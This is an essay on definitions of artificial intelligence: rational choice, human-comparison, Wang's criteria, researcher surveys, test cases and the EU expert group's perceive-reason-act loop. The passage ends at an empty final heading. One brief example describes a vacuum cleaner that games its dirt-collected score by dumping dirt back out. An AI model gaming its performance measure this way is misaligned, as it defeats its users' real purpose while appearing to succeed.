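# Whether Artificial Intelligence Should Be Defined as Goal-Directed Rational Choice

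## What artificial intelligence has been taken to mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that seem to require intelligence, and that tries to work out what intelligence is. The name dates from 1955. Researchers have since proposed many definitions but agreed on none. Some compare machines with human beings. Others list abilities a machine must have, such as perceiving, reasoning and acting, or focus on learning and adaptation. The field's most widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition, 2009), instead defines an intelligent machine as one that picks the best available action for reaching its goal, and many researchers have followed it.

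As Wang (2019) argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, how AI is defined influences the path research takes, and lawmakers who want to regulate AI have to say what the term covers.

### A field, a kind of system and a property

The phrase "artificial intelligence" has three meanings. It can refer to a field of research, as when somebody takes a degree in it. It can also refer to a kind of system, as when a hospital buys "an AI" to read X-rays. Finally, it can refer to a property, intelligence, that a machine might have to some degree.

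Writers who set out to define artificial intelligence can easily end up defining intelligence instead. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening section of a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, keeps the two separate. It defines the field as the study of "the synthesis and analysis of computational agents that act intelligently", and then explains what acting intelligently involves. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell replaced the question "What is AI?" with "What is intelligence?" in a 1997 paper, and answered that intelligence is rationality. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) objects that Wang makes the same substitution, promising a definition of AI but defining only intelligence.

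The complaint is partly fair, because fifty years of work that produced nothing intelligent could still be AI research. But the swap is understandable, since nobody can define a field that aims at intelligent machines without some notion of intelligence. It helps to use separate terms: "AI" for the field, "AI system" for a particular machine or program, and "intelligence" for the property.

The word "artificial" causes less trouble. Poole and Mackworth illustrate it with tsunamis. A tsunami that people set off with a bomb is artificial but real, whereas one in computer graphics is fake. They add that intelligence cannot be fake, because whatever acts intelligently is intelligent. But according to Rapaport, one of the philosopher John Searle's arguments is essentially that an artificial intelligence is not an intelligence, precisely because it is artificial.

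### The words for goals and choices

Most of the vocabulary in this debate applies to a robot vacuum cleaner, the running example in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook. The cleaner is an *agent*, meaning anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. It takes in information through a dirt sensor and acts with its wheels and suction motor. The term is broad enough that Poole and Mackworth apply it to thermostats, worms and countries. Russell and Norvig allow that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after somebody types in 2 + 2, but they don't think this would help anyone understand the calculator.

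A couple might buy the cleaner because one of them is allergic to dust. Their *purpose*, what they use the machine for, is air they can both breathe. The machine's *goal*, which legal texts call an objective, is the outcome towards which its behaviour tends, presumably a clean floor. The goal can differ from the purpose because the purpose belongs to the people using the machine. The *performance measure* is the standard by which a designer or judge scores the agent, and it may not match either the goal or the purpose.

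Choosing the right performance measure is harder than it looks. Russell and Norvig point out that if the designer scores the cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, it can get a top score by repeatedly cleaning the floor and dumping the dirt back out. The allergic owner would still be sneezing. They suggest awarding a point for each clean square of floor at each moment, perhaps with a deduction for electricity used and noise made.

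A goal only divides outcomes into those that achieve it and those that don't, so it can't rank several cleaning routes that all leave the floor clean, even if one takes twice as long or wakes the baby. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferable outcomes. *Optimisation* is the search through the options, here the possible routes and timings, for the one that scores highest on a given measure. When the result of a route is uncertain, for example because the bedroom door may be shut, *rational choice* means taking the action with the highest utility on average, given what the agent has perceived and knows.

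A machine doesn't have to represent goals or calculate utilities to count as rational, however. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares that sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If it earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, no other agent can expect to do better. They therefore count it as rational, although it contains no utility function and no representation of a clean floor. If each movement loses a point, the same rule does poorly, because the cleaner keeps moving between two clean squares until the last time step.

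The last term, *instrumental rationality*, means skill in choosing means to an end, whatever the end is. A cleaner that is good at planning routes would be just as good at it when removing evidence for a burglar. Aristotle wrote that a doctor deliberates only about how to heal, not about whether to, and Russell and Norvig quote the passage as the sketch of an algorithm. In their second edition, they credit Allen Newell and Herbert Simon with turning it into a working program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), some 2,300 years later.

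### Definitions from Dartmouth to McCarthy

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application. In August 1955, John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, and Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a two-month study by ten people the following summer. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy later recalled that he chose the name "to nail the flag to the mast" because he was disappointed that so few contributors to a recent volume had written about making machines behave intelligently.

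*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that it is possible in principle to describe all of learning, and "any other feature of intelligence", precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Rapaport notes that this sentence does not mention humans, though the next one includes among the study's aims getting machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

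McCarthy's 1956 mailing list, *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem*, defines the problem more bluntly, as making a machine behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This sentence does not appear in the 1955 proposal by McCarthy and colleagues, but it is easy to credit it to the proposal because one copy of the full typescript has the list attached at the end.

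That typescript also shows that Minsky and Rochester were thinking about goals from the start, though neither went on to define AI in terms of them. In a statement of research plans, Minsky describes a machine that learns by trial and error. Given a criterion of success or failure, a trainer can bring it to show "goal-seeking" behaviour. Rochester describes solving a problem as starting from a desired future condition, "a goal", and then predicting which action would bring it about.

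Minsky's well-known 1968 definition keeps the comparison with humans, describing AI as the science of getting machines to do "things that would require intelligence if done by men". Rapaport thinks the comparison is unnecessary and the last four words can be deleted. But most people have a rough idea of which tasks take thought when a person does them, and without the comparison, a reader must already know what intelligence is to use the definition. Keeping the comparison also causes a problem, because long division takes thought when a person does it, so a pocket calculator would count as AI.

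McCarthy's later definition does not use humans as the standard for intelligence. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer page for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) defines AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines" and intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" narrows the definition considerably. A vacuum cleaner becomes more intelligent if it gets a better way of working out its route, but not if it gets a stronger motor, even though the motor also helps it clean more floors. People, many animals and some machines have intelligence in this sense, in varying kinds and degrees. In an interview for the Computer History Museum, published as *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), McCarthy similarly says that intelligence is about the ability to do certain things, whether the doer is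 "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism".

McCarthy did not think this definition was sufficient. The next question on his page is whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on relating it to human intelligence. He answers "Not yet", because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent. So although the definition doesn't mention human beings, people still rely on a comparison with them when deciding what counts as intelligent.

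### Russell and Norvig's four kinds of definition

By the 1990s there were enough textbook definitions of artificial intelligence to sort. Russell and Norvig collect eight and divide them into four kinds, according to whether they concern thought or behaviour and whether they measure success against human performance or an ideal. The ideal, which they call rationality, is doing the "right thing" given what one knows.

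One way to define artificial intelligence is by comparison with human thought. In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote of "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense". By this standard, a program must work through a problem the way a person does, and it fails if it finds the right answer by a method no person uses. Newell and Simon applied this standard to their General Problem Solver (GPS). *What Is AI?*, the corresponding section of Russell and Norvig's fourth edition, reports that they cared less about whether the program solved its problems than about how the order and timing of its steps compared with those of human subjects.

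Some definitions measure AI against human behaviour. The textbook by Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight (1991) defines AI as getting computers to do "things at which, at the moment, people are better", so a task stops being part of AI once computers match people at it. The strictest standard of this kind is the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a computer passes if an interrogator who puts written questions to it cannot tell whether a person or a computer is answering. McCarthy accepts that a machine that passes should certainly count as intelligent, but objects that a machine might be intelligent and still know too little about people to imitate one. Russell and Norvig compare the test with aeronautical engineering, which does not aim to build aircraft that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

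Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott's 1985 definition, "the study of mental faculties through the use of computational models", falls under rational thought. On this view, a system succeeds if its conclusions follow from its premises or, when it reasons with probabilities, if its beliefs fit the evidence. This tradition dates back to Aristotle's logic and has had trouble with scale. According to Russell and Norvig, a problem with only a few hundred facts can exhaust the resources of any computer that has no guidance about which steps to try first. A more basic difficulty is that a machine could reason correctly without ever doing anything.

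Russell and Norvig choose the remaining definition, rational action. One of their two examples, from a 1998 textbook by Poole and colleagues, is "the study of the design of intelligent agents". An agent succeeds if its actions bring about the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome, however it arrives at them. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove by reflex is rational in this sense, and usually works better than thinking first.

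Russell and Norvig's four categories are neater than the definitions placed in them. The phrase from Poole and colleagues includes neither rationality nor goals; Russell and Norvig supply both. They put Patrick Winston's 1992 definition, "the computations that make it possible to perceive, reason, and act", under rational thought, even though it ends in action. They put Nils Nilsson's 1998 textbook under rational action, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same book for the view that AI is the field devoted to building something that can pass Turing's test, which is a human standard. The categories are probably best treated as aims a researcher might have, since they are less reliable as a record of who believed what.

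Russell and Norvig report that the rational-action approach has prevailed for most of the field's history, and they give two reasons. It is more general than correct reasoning, which is only one way of arriving at a good action. Its standard is also mathematically exact, so designers can often derive from it an agent that provably meets it. These are good reasons to adopt rational action as a research strategy, but it is less clear that they are good reasons to adopt it as a definition. A standard can be convenient to work with and still exclude systems that everybody calls AI, or include devices as simple as a thermostat. It is therefore still unclear which definition serves best, and how much of the popularity of rational action comes from its merits as a definition.

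Russell and Norvig define the right thing to do by "the objective that we provide to the agent". By that standard, a vacuum cleaner is exactly as intelligent when it removes evidence for a burglar as when it helps somebody breathe. Poole and Mackworth also judge agents by how they act, but for them acting intelligently includes taking account of consequences, "including the effects on society and the environment". That leaves at least some room to say that a machine serving a bad purpose falls short as an intelligent machine. It remains open whether pursuing a goal well shows anything about the goal's worth and, if it doesn't, whether a definition of AI should also require a good purpose.

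## Setting the criteria a definition of AI must meet

Judging whether rational choice is a good definition of AI requires criteria for a good definition, and those criteria depend heavily on what the definition is for.

### What a definition is for

The most modest job of a definition is to report how people already use a term. Wang calls this a dictionary definition, and he thinks AI has a fairly clear one, which is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor could use it to decide whether a paper on route planning falls within the journal's scope. It would be little help to a doctoral student looking for a project, because AI researchers have done many unrelated things. The student needs what Wang calls a working definition, which states what a researcher is trying to build or explain and may depart from common usage. Rapaport makes much the same distinction between backward-looking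 and forward-looking definitions, and he notes how concepts shift as a science develops. For example, scientists first thought atoms were indivisible, and they kept the word after learning that atoms can be divided.

Legislators need a definition for a different purpose, which is to establish who has to file a report or pay a fine under a law. The officials and judges who apply the definition mostly did not write it, and some of the companies they deal with would prefer not to be covered. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which city employees did not regard automated licence plate readers as AI, although the readers depend on software that recognises characters in images. A rule about "AI" that left the term undefined could easily have missed these devices. Krafft and colleagues therefore want a policy definition to cover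 both existing and future systems, make sense to non-experts, and give officials a basis for reporting and oversight.

A definition that does one of these jobs well can do another badly. Rich and Knight define AI as getting computers to do things at which people are currently better, which gives a laboratory a sensible direction. But under a statute that used this definition, a program that diagnoses cancers would fall outside the law once it outperformed doctors, which is about when hospitals would start relying on it. Wang's own definition, which ties intelligence to adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources, would exempt a bank's fixed formula for refusing loans. A legislature worried about unfair loan decisions might sensibly cover even simple statistical methods that no AI laboratory would make its main research goal.

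"This would make a bad law" is therefore a weak objection to a definition offered as a research aim. Russell and Norvig offer rational action mainly as such an aim, so it is fair to judge it first as a guide to research and only then for other uses.

### Wang's four criteria

Wang takes his criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar problem with the word "probability". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap called his solution *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. One of his examples was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept with a narrower one that excludes them. This departed from common usage, but it let zoologists state many more general truths about the group. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful, and as simple as the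 other three requirements allow.

The criterion of similarity to usage rules out several kinds of definition of intelligence. If an average human being fails to meet a definition, it is a definition of something else. A definition that only human beings could meet is no better, since people talk sensibly about intelligent animals and machines. A definition that covers all software is too broad, because most people do not consider a program that sorts a list intelligent. Wang is happy to ignore some usage, such as advertisers' habit of calling any improved product "intelligent".

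An exact definition draws a boundary that people can apply. Defining intelligence as "thinking" or "having a mind" does not do this, because those terms are vague too. If intelligence comes in degrees, as Wang believes, the definition should also give some guidance on how to determine the degree. Mathematics does not fully solve this problem, because someone still has to decide what the symbols refer to in the world. For example, the axioms of probability are precise, but people still argue about how to apply them.

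Wang's idea of fruitfulness differs somewhat from Carnap's. Carnap called a concept fruitful if it appears in many general laws, as the zoologists' concept of fish does. For Wang, who has engineers in mind, a fruitful definition lets a research team decide which features of human intelligence their machine has to reproduce and which they can leave out. It also distinguishes AI from neighbouring fields such as psychology. He values simplicity mostly because a simple concept is easier to use.

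A definition often gains on one criterion by losing on another. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 attempts, including the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. That definition is very simple, and as exact as the tests are. But it is nearly useless for machines because, as Wang points out, an engineer can build a system that does well on an IQ test and can do nothing else. The collection also includes a dictionary entry that lists memory, knowledge, experience, understanding, reasoning, imagination and judgement. This entry stays close to what people mean by intelligence, but nobody could use it to decide which systems are intelligent.

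The rational-choice definition, "the best action for the goal", is short and can be made mathematically exact. But under this definition, a program that finds the best action by checking every possibility counts as highly intelligent. Wang observes that people usually do not regard exhaustive checking as intelligent, even when it solves the problem perfectly.

Wang concludes that choosing a definition means taking a weighted sum of the four criteria, with each researcher setting the weights. A judge would presumably give the most weight to exactness, and a laboratory researcher to fruitfulness. The criteria are therefore more useful for identifying poor definitions than for choosing the best one. None of them concerns whether a machine serves a good end. Anyone who wants the definition of AI to require a good purpose would have to show that people already use the term that way, or that doing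 so would improve research or law.

### How people use the term

How closely a definition matches usage is the criterion that surveys can test. If researchers mostly mean rational choice when they speak of AI, that counts in favour of defining AI as rational choice.

Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019, recruiting mainly through mailing lists. In May, 18 of the 98 respondents accepted an invitation to write their own definition of AI. Two members of the team sorted these definitions into Russell and Norvig's four kinds and judged that 13 of them (72%) used an ideal standard rather than a human one. In July, they offered 86 researchers a choice of four definitions, one of each kind, and 65% picked one with an ideal standard. By contrast, 57% of the definitions they found in policy documents compared AI with human thought or behaviour. They examined 40 such documents,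 published between 2017 and 2019, and found that 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it.

Sweeney (2003), in *That's AI?*, examined researchers' work rather than their stated aims. She took the 1,374 scientific works cited in the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, set aside 378 that were not AI research or that she could not locate, and classified the remaining 996. By her count, 987 aimed at ideal thinking or behaviour, and only 27 modelled how people think or behave. The classes overlap, so nearly all of the 27 are also among the 987. Her smaller totals are inconsistent (she gives the number of works on ideal thinking as 769 in one place and 791 in another), but the gap between 987 and 27 is far too wide for that to matter.

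These figures are good evidence that most AI researchers do not use imitation of people as their standard, but much weaker evidence that they use rational choice, because "ideal" covers correct reasoning as well as effective action. More than three quarters of the works Sweeney classified fell under ideal thinking, and only 192 concerned ideal behaviour alone. She also drew her sample from the bibliography of two authors who favour the rational approach.

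In the July survey, Krafft and colleagues represented ideal thought with a line from Google describing AI as "computer programming that learns and adapts", which mentions neither ideals nor thought. A researcher who believed that AI is all about learning would probably have picked it and been counted as a supporter of the ideal standard. The written definitions were also hard to sort, and the two coders at first agreed on only 56% of them.

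Researchers surveyed about intelligence selected criteria related to learning much more often than goal achievement. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected complete answers from 303 researchers in fields including language processing, machine learning and neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents selected every criterion relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". Of the respondents, 86% selected generalisation, 83% adaptability, 83% reasoning and 70% planning. Goal achievement was selected by 55%, fewer than selected perception. Respondents did not rank the criteria, so the percentages show only how many found each one relevant.

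Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions of intelligence shows a similar divide between how the public and AI researchers use the word. All 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups mention learning, acquiring knowledge, adapting or profiting from experience, and none mentions a goal. Goals or purposes appear in about five of the 35 definitions from psychologists and ten of the 18 from AI researchers. AI researchers seem to have added goals to the concept, perhaps because engineers need a way to tell whether a machine works.

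The two patterns conflict less than they appear to, because part of the difference comes from wording. Højer and colleagues described goal achievement as "accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks", which sounds like a narrow, specialised program, and generalisation as successfully handling new types of data and situations. Even someone who firmly believes in the rational-choice definition might therefore select generalisation and not goal achievement.

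A goal sets the standard of success, while generalisation helps a system meet that standard when circumstances change. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner judges it by whether the floor is clean, but the machine seems clever because it copes with a flat it has never been in before. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that this definition already includes learning and adaptation, because an agent needs both to succeed in many different settings. This reconciles the surveys fairly well, but it doesn't settle the hard case of a machine that reaches its goal perfectly in one unchanging setting and never learns anything.

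### What the surveys cannot show

None of these samples supports a firm conclusion. Even if the 18 researchers who wrote definitions for Krafft and colleagues had been a random sample, a result of 13 out of 18 would be compatible with a true proportion anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten. The sample was not random, because only about a fifth of respondents cared enough to write a definition. Krafft and colleagues repeated both surveys with people they reached through social media and professional contacts, and the results were in the same direction, but those samples were not random either.

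The largest survey has the same weakness. The AGI Sentinel Initiative (AGISI), a group that wanted to clear up myths about AI, gathered 567 responses on how to define human and machine intelligence. The invitation, Lewis's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, asked recipients to pass it on to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested. It also offered to consider respondents' definitions for publication under their names, which gave anyone with a favorite definition a good reason to reply. According to Wang, the project identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence. That is decent evidence that people disagree, but it is little help in judging which view is most common among researchers.

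Højer and colleagues also recruited through mailing lists and social media. In one call for participants, *What do we even mean by 'intelligence'*, Heinrich (2024) wrote that researchers "often talk past each other". Most respondents were academics working in Europe or North America, and only 16% counted building intelligent technology among their research goals. The survey therefore covers people who study language, brains and learning machines, many of whom would not say they are trying to build AI.

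A fixed list of options also distorts survey results, because it records which options people prefer but not whether they reject them all. One respondent, who thought the notion of intelligence was tainted by its history in eugenics, complained that the form required at least one selection, "so I chose some, but under duress".

The survey answers about particular machines are also dated. In the winter of 2024–25, about 29% of the respondents to Højer and colleagues agreed that current language-model systems were intelligent, but the systems have improved greatly since. Krafft and colleagues did their work in 2019, before most people had used a language model. The answers about criteria may well be less dated, but only a new survey could confirm that.

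### The case against a one-sentence definition

Perhaps it is a mistake to want a definition of this kind. Rapaport thinks one-sentence definitions are acceptable only for dictionaries and quick overviews. He suspects that intelligence is a family-resemblance concept, meaning that its instances share overlapping similarities but no single feature common to all. If so, any short definition will exclude some instances of intelligence or include things that aren't intelligent. He says that understanding AI properly takes at least an encyclopedia article, a textbook or a research programme. He proposes defining AI as "computational cognition", and explains cognition with a long list that includes belief, emotion, language, memory and planning. Working out what these items amount to is then part of the research.

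In 2016, a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running Stanford project, wrote that the lack of an accepted definition had probably helped the field grow, because researchers followed a rough sense of direction and got on with their work. The remark appears in AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021). Krafft and colleagues credit it to Philip Agre, a former AI researcher turned critic of the field, but it is the panel's. The claim is plausible, since a strict definition in 1956 might have excluded methods that later worked. But the panel doesn't compare AI with a field whose researchers agreed on a definition early, so the claim remains a guess.

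The linguist Emily Bender makes a more hostile version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. Someone who agrees might prefer to drop the term from laws and regulate license plate readers or loan decisions by name. That would work for technologies legislators already know about, but not for ones that haven't been invented yet.

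The main reply is that people who do not state a definition usually end up with an unstated one. Wang argues that anyone who claims to be doing AI reveals a working definition through the projects they choose and the tests they accept, and that it is better to state it so others can criticise it. Without a stated definition, according to Sweeney, one group's progress does not count as success for another group with a different idea of AI, and funders have nothing to measure progress against. The Stanford panel agrees that a definition "remains important", and adopts one from Nils Nilsson that ties intelligence to functioning "appropriately and with foresight".

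When a contract or law depends on a definition of AI, somebody eventually has to decide whether a system meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI updated their agreement in October 2025 so that some of Microsoft's rights would last until OpenAI declared that it had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human-level abilities in all areas. A panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. That panel, like a court, needs a test it can apply, and an encyclopedia article would not be much use for that.

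Rapaport's point holds in a weaker form. A one-sentence definition cannot contain everything worth knowing about AI, and even a good one will have awkward borderline cases. But people often agree on cases even when they disagree on wording. In their May survey, Krafft and colleagues also asked whether six technologies were AI. Of the researchers, 93% agreed at least somewhat that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was AI, and 80% said the same of plate readers. Only 11% said it of an infrared camera, and nobody said it of binoculars. So one sensible way to judge a definition is to apply it to particular systems and see whether people can accept the results.

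### Six test cases

The following systems are a reasonable set of test cases because each has some of the features that definitions of AI rely on and lacks others.

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21. It counts as an agent, and it is natural to describe it as trying to keep the room warm. The Stanford panel places it near the pocket calculator on the spectrum of intelligence, but also says that such simple devices bear little resemblance to today's AI.

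A *linear regression* predicts one quantity from another using a straight line. To predict a flat's price from its floor area, an analyst has a computer find the two numbers, *a* and *b*, that minimise the sum of (price − *a* − *b* × area)² over a set of past sales. This is optimisation in the strict sense and a modest form of learning from data, but it only produces a prediction, and a person decides what to do with it.

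A *minimax chess program* looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each position it reaches. It then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always makes the strongest reply. It is an almost pure case of acting for a goal, and it learns nothing from one game to the next. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a similar but very fast program. Sweeney reports that it could evaluate 100 million positions a second and did not learn, and that IBM's web pages at the time denied that it used AI. She adds that whether IBM was right depends on what one means by AI.

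Russell and Norvig use a floor-cleaning robot as a running example. Of the six technologies in the May survey, only the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner seriously divided the researchers, with 60% classing it as AI. Many people will therefore object to a definition that puts it firmly on either side.

A *language model continuing text* receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The model has learned from an enormous amount of writing and can produce an essay or a proof this way, but it isn't obvious what outcome in the world, if any, its behaviour is directed towards.

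*The same model run as a coding agent* sits inside a program that executes its output as computer commands and feeds back the results. When a user asks it to fix a software fault, it reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The model's parameters are the same as before. If a definition counts the agent as AI and the model that only continues text as something less, it must be classifying the combination of model, tools and instructions, and it should make that explicit. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, slightly fewer respondents called language-model agents intelligent than said the same of chatbots. We would expect the reverse if people judged intelligence mainly by the pursuit of goals, although the agents of late 2024 were far less capable than today's.

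## Drafting a definition from perception, reasoning and action

The simplest way to draft a definition of AI is to list what an AI system does. Patrick Winston's 1992 textbook gives a well-known short definition of AI as the study of "the computations that make it possible to perceive, reason, and act". It includes no goal and no measure of how well a machine performs. It also leaves open how the three abilities fit together and whether a machine with only two of them would count as AI.

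The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *A definition of AI* (2018) fills in much of what Winston left out. The Group wrote it for the European Commission so that people without a technical background could discuss AI ethics and policy in the same terms as experts. The Group warns that its account is "a very crude oversimplification of the state of the art", but it is detailed enough to test.

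### The floor-cleaning robot, stage by stage

The Group's example is a robot that cleans a floor when it is dirty. The first stage is sensing. A system needs sensors that can detect whatever matters to its goal, so the Group gives the robot a camera. A thermometer would not help it find dust. The Group also counts keyboards and websites as sensors, so software without a body can perceive.

The robot receives the camera's picture as a sequence of 0s and 1s, which it has to interpret to determine whether the floor is dirty or clean. The Group stresses that this is easy for people and hard for a machine. The robot then chooses the best action, which is to start cleaning if the floor is dirty and to stay still otherwise.

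The robot carries out its decision through *actuators*. These could be wheels and brushes, but the Group also counts software, such as a program that sends a vacuum cleaner the signal to start. Cleaning changes the floor, so the next picture will be different and the robot goes through the stages again. The stages therefore form a loop, which Winston's three verbs only imply.

A robot like this never gets better at cleaning, and the Group describes it as a very basic kind of AI system. A *learning* system looks at the floor after acting, judges how well it cleaned and changes its rules accordingly. If dried honey is still there after one pass, the system might learn to make two.

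The robot can also learn before anyone switches it on at home. Engineers take a neural network, a web of small processing units with adjustable connections, and show it many pictures of floors that people have labelled clean or dirty. A training procedure adjusts the connections until the network's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The engineers then test the network on new pictures, and it will always get some wrong.

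The Group's final definition covers learning in two places. Its description of AI systems mentions only adapting behaviour by analysing the effects of previous actions, and makes this optional. Its description of AI as a scientific discipline lists machine learning in general among the techniques. A robot trained only on labelled photographs would therefore count as an AI system and as a product of machine learning, but not as a system that adapts its behaviour.

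### A list of abilities and a standard of success

The Group presents the loop as the way a system achieves rationality, not as a rival to rational choice. It reasons that because intelligence is a vague concept, AI researchers mostly work with rationality instead, meaning the ability to choose the best action for a goal with the resources available. It therefore describes an AI system as "first and foremost rational", citing Russell and Norvig's textbook. The system achieves this rationality, according to the Group, by perceiving, reasoning, deciding and acting.

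So the Group treats rationality as the goal and the loop as the way to achieve it. But having a list of abilities is different from performing well, and a machine can meet either requirement without the other. Suppose a technician wires the robot's decision stage backwards. The robot photographs the floor, correctly concludes that it is dirty, and stays still. Once somebody else has swept up, it starts vacuuming. The robot has every stage of the loop but is hopeless at getting the floor clean.

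Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner in a two-square world is the opposite case, since they count it as rational although it does hardly any reasoning. The Group's own robot decides by an equally simple rule, and nearly all the difficulty in that example lies in interpreting the picture.

The word "best" is also a problem. The Group acknowledges that AI systems do not always choose the best action, because they run short of time or computing power, and it calls this *bounded rationality*. Yet its final definition describes AI systems as "deciding the best action(s) to take". Taken literally, this excludes a robot that settles for a decent route because it has no time to find the shortest one. Presumably the Group meant that a system looks for the best action, or finds the best one it can. The Group also does not explain how to compare actions whose results are uncertain. The rational-choice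 definition compares them by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The Group started from a definition that the Commission had published in April 2018. It dropped the requirement of some autonomy and the phrase "intelligent behaviour", which had made the original circular. It added that humans design the system and that the goal is "complex". The Group probably added "complex" to exclude thermostats, but it offers no test of complexity, and keeping a floor clean is not obviously a more complex goal than keeping a room warm.

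Still, a list of abilities has an advantage over a standard of success because it names parts people can build and inspect. If the owner complains that the robot skips the hall, an engineer can check the picture, then how the robot interpreted it, then the command sent to the motor. Perhaps the training photographs showed only pale tiles and the hall has a dark carpet. The Group warns about this kind of fault because a system trained on unbalanced data may also treat some groups of people unfairly. Checking whether the robot chose the best action is harder, because the engineer would have to know what else it could have done and how each alternative would have turned out.

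### Robots without a central reasoning stage

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began building robots that did not fit the loop. He stacked simple behaviours in layers, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer steered the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. The layers ran at the same time, and higher ones could override lower ones. The robot never built a model of the room to plan from. Brooks argued that a robot that keeps stopping to update its internal model will be slow and easily confused, whereas it can get current information by looking at the room again.

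The objection is awkward for a definition whose standard example is a floor cleaner, because Brooks later co-founded iRobot, the company that launched the Roomba.

Whether the definition succeeds depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means a separate stage that builds a model and draws conclusions from it, Brooks's robots don't reason, and the definition excludes machines that roboticists have regarded as AI for decades. If it means whatever processing selects the action, they do reason, since something has to settle whether avoiding the chair leg takes priority over wandering. The broader reading seems better, because it concerns what a system can do and not how its designer divided it into parts. But a thermostat also selects its action, by comparing two temperatures, so anyone who takes the broader reading has to exclude the thermostat by some other means or accept it as AI. The rational-choice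 definition avoids this dilemma because it doesn't mention reasoning, though it has its own trouble with thermostats.

### When training merges the stages

Engineers can also remove the boundaries between stages unintentionally. If they train a single neural network to turn the robot's camera images directly into motor commands, the robot may clean very well, but the network might not have a point where interpreting the image ends and deciding begins.

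Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, doubt that the boundaries between a machine's parts were ever more than a convenience. They argue that people like to divide the world into objects with edges, and so they divide a machine into a sensing module and a perception module, although science does not require it. A neural network computes a long series of operations on large arrays of numbers. Calling some of these operations "planning" or "belief" adds nothing to the mathematics and may hide what the network is doing.

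A defender of the loop can instead describe the machine as a whole. The robot takes in pictures and cleans in a way that depends sensibly on what they show, which is enough to justify saying that it perceives and acts. But the engineer can then no longer check the interpretation separately from the decision, at least not without a lot of extra work, so the account loses much of its main advantage for the systems that most need inspecting. The Expert Group discusses "black-box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace back to a reason, but it treats them as an issue for AI in general and not as a difficulty for its definition.

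Gardner and Baulin question the idea of an agent, a bounded thing that senses, decides and pursues goals, and not only its division into stages. They think this idea may be holding AI research back. Researchers do not agree on what an agent is, and some formal definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents. Much of the vocabulary comes from describing human beings. In their view, the "agents" that engineers build from language models only appear to have agency. They would rather see more work on intelligence that arises from many parts interacting, as in an ant colony, or from the physical properties of a material.

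The argument is right that the definitions are a mess and that a thermostat satisfies the broad ones, but its point about mathematics proves less than it seems to. Saying that a chess program "is trying to trap the queen" also adds nothing to the program's code, yet it is a good way to predict the next move. The loop may also apply to the ant colony, even if it explains little about how the colony works. No single ant surveys the territory, but the colony as a whole takes in information about food and acts on it.

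Their argument is also about which research will succeed, and it starts from the observation that work on agents had not yet produced human-level AI. Systems built as agents have improved a great deal since they wrote in September 2025, so that premise is weaker now. They advise against abandoning the agent framework before somebody has thoroughly tested an alternative. They also concede that systems without clear agents could be harder to predict and control, which would matter a lot to a regulator who needs to know what to switch off.

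### How the list of abilities entered the law

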